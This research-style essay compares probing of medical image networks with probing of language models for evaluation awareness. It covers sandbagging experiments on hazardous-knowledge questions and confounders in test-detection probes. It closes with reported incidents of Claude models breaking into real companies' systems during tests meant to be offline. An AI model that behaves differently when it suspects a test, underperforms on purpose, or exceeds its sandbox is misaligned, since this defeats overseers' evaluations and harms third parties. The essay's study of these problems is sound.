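An evaluator needs to test a fine-tuning procedure both on locked models, which have an ability but hide it, and on models that never had it. Testing only locked models shows how often the procedure misses the ability, but not how strongly a success indicates that the ability was already there. Suppose the procedure recovers the ability in 90% of locked models but also produces it in 30% of models that never had it. A success then multiplies the odds that the ability was already there by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or about one seventh.

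Comparing a model with a randomly initialized network tests whether any earlier training mattered, while comparing it with a network trained on everyday photographs tests whether medical training did. In their comparison, Glocker and colleagues found that medical training hardly mattered for predicting race. Probes that Kim and colleagues fitted on six networks, four of which had learned only from general images, also predicted race, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90. These results fit poorly with Marzyeh Ghassemi's explanation, quoted in Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, that disease models learn to predict other traits during training.

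The purpose of the test determines whether it matters if fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it. A hospital auditing its disease model needs to know what the model had already learned. An evaluator worried about misuse may not care where a dangerous skill came from if an attacker could do the same training. For that evaluator, the cost of the data and computing power matters more.

### Probing a model for whether it recognizes a test

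Frontier evaluators have begun using probes to study a problem that does not arise with X-ray networks. A language model may recognize that it is being tested and then behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Asking a model whether it is being tested can suggest to it that it is, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, instead looked for signs of this recognition in the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

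Their best general-purpose probe came from simple pairs of prompts. Each pair asked whether the model was undergoing an evaluation, and ended once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The team subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" to get a direction, *v*. To classify a new prompt, they calculated

score = average of *h*ₜ · *v* over all tokens *t*

where *h*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*. A high score means that the prompt looks like a test.

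On a standard set of test and real-use excerpts, this probe had an AUC of 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598. The team chose the best of the model's 80 layers by its score on the same excerpts, so 0.816 is probably a little too high, but the gap between the probe and these baselines is large. The probe also classified many existing safety tests as tests, including all the prompts in one about insider trading and 94% of those in one about deliberate underperformance.

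The team then checked whether the model used this information. They told it to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a sentence suggesting real use to the prompt recovered 83%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model does not use this representation when it follows an instruction to underperform. Their changes to the activations may also have been too small, since the later work on password-locked models found that such changes have no effect until the activations pass a threshold. The result from Nguyen and colleagues shows that the model encoded the difference between tests and real use, but not that the difference affected its behaviour.

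Confounders are as much of a problem here as they are in medical images. Test questions often come in a fixed layout with four lettered options, and real users seldom write that way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by having a language model rewrite ordinary user requests in the format of a benchmark. She trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual requests, and another on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

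| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognize the layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect.

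The second probe appears to perform much better, but it may have learned to recognize the dataset that its casual test prompts came from. Those prompts are the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations, and the probe was trained on other lines from the same dataset. An opening line need not reveal that it belongs to a test. X-ray researchers would want external validation, with casual test prompts from a source not used in the probe's training.

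*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a different control. Its probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts that match in task, style and length and differ only in whether the wording points to a test or to real use. This controls for layout, but some of the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe may partly detect those words.

### From recognizing a test to acting on it

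Outsiders can't probe the internals of closed models, so they have to question the models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations, and asked questions about each record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. The models' AUCs for distinguishing tests from real conversations ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company scored highest.

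The wording of the questions mattered, as in other kinds of elicitation. The team chose questions for each model based on its performance on a small practice set, and found that using one fixed set for all models could lower the AUC by up to 0.08. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. That holds only if they found good questions and the models answered honestly, and they note that nobody has tested whether the models did.

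The real conversations also contained a confounder. Every model judged a coding session more realistic when Claude had written the AI's side of it. On average, the models answered "evaluation" to 41% of the questions about real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% for sessions with a GPT model and 60% for Gemini. A comparison that used Claude's sessions for real use and another model's for tests would therefore overstate how well the models can tell the two apart.

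In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* quotes this result from Anthropic's report on the model. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100% on this measure, so the figure should be compared with the rate of false alarms in real use. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor.

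A model can also recognize a test without acting on that recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to showing whether a model does act on it. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine the model's internal states during simulated audits, and a second model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

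This is another model's judgement about a connection, and it doesn't measure what Mythos 5.2 would have done without the recognition. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, Anthropic would have to suppress the recognition and compare the behaviour, much as medical researchers remove race from a network's features and check the diagnoses. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic and others have done this with earlier models and found that the behaviour changed.

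Other results suggest that the effect varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were in a test, and another in which recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated.

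Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to the models' internals. Without it, they can tell that a model recognizes a test only when its output mentions this, which rarely happened in the tests of Opus 4.6.

### Who may look after release

By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to Trafton. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on a device after it goes on sale and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

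Such reports begin when something visibly goes wrong with one patient. The CheXpert model caught 77% of effusions in White patients and 71% in Black patients, but no single case would show this gap because each missed effusion looks like an ordinary error. A hospital would need about 830 patients with effusions in each group, along with each patient's race and a reliable diagnosis, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

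Hospitals can at least run that comparison themselves, because they have the patients and the outcomes. Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers Trafton interviewed, recommends that hospitals test any outside model on their own data before relying on it, since fairness at one hospital may not carry over to another. They need only the model's outputs for this. Finding out whether the model encodes race is harder, because it requires the model's internal features, which a commercial product may not reveal.

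The public can test frontier models more widely than hospitals can test medical models, but can inspect them less. Millions of users can try any prompt they like, which is how people found that a model could name the author of an unpublished draft. Users can't see a closed model's internal states or test records, which outside evaluators get only by agreement with the developer. Anthropic gave METR such access in October 2026, and OpenAI gave access to four outside assessors in November.

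An earlier exchange between Anthropic and METR shows how an outsider's request can help. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company came across this set in August while assembling material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no further incidents as serious.
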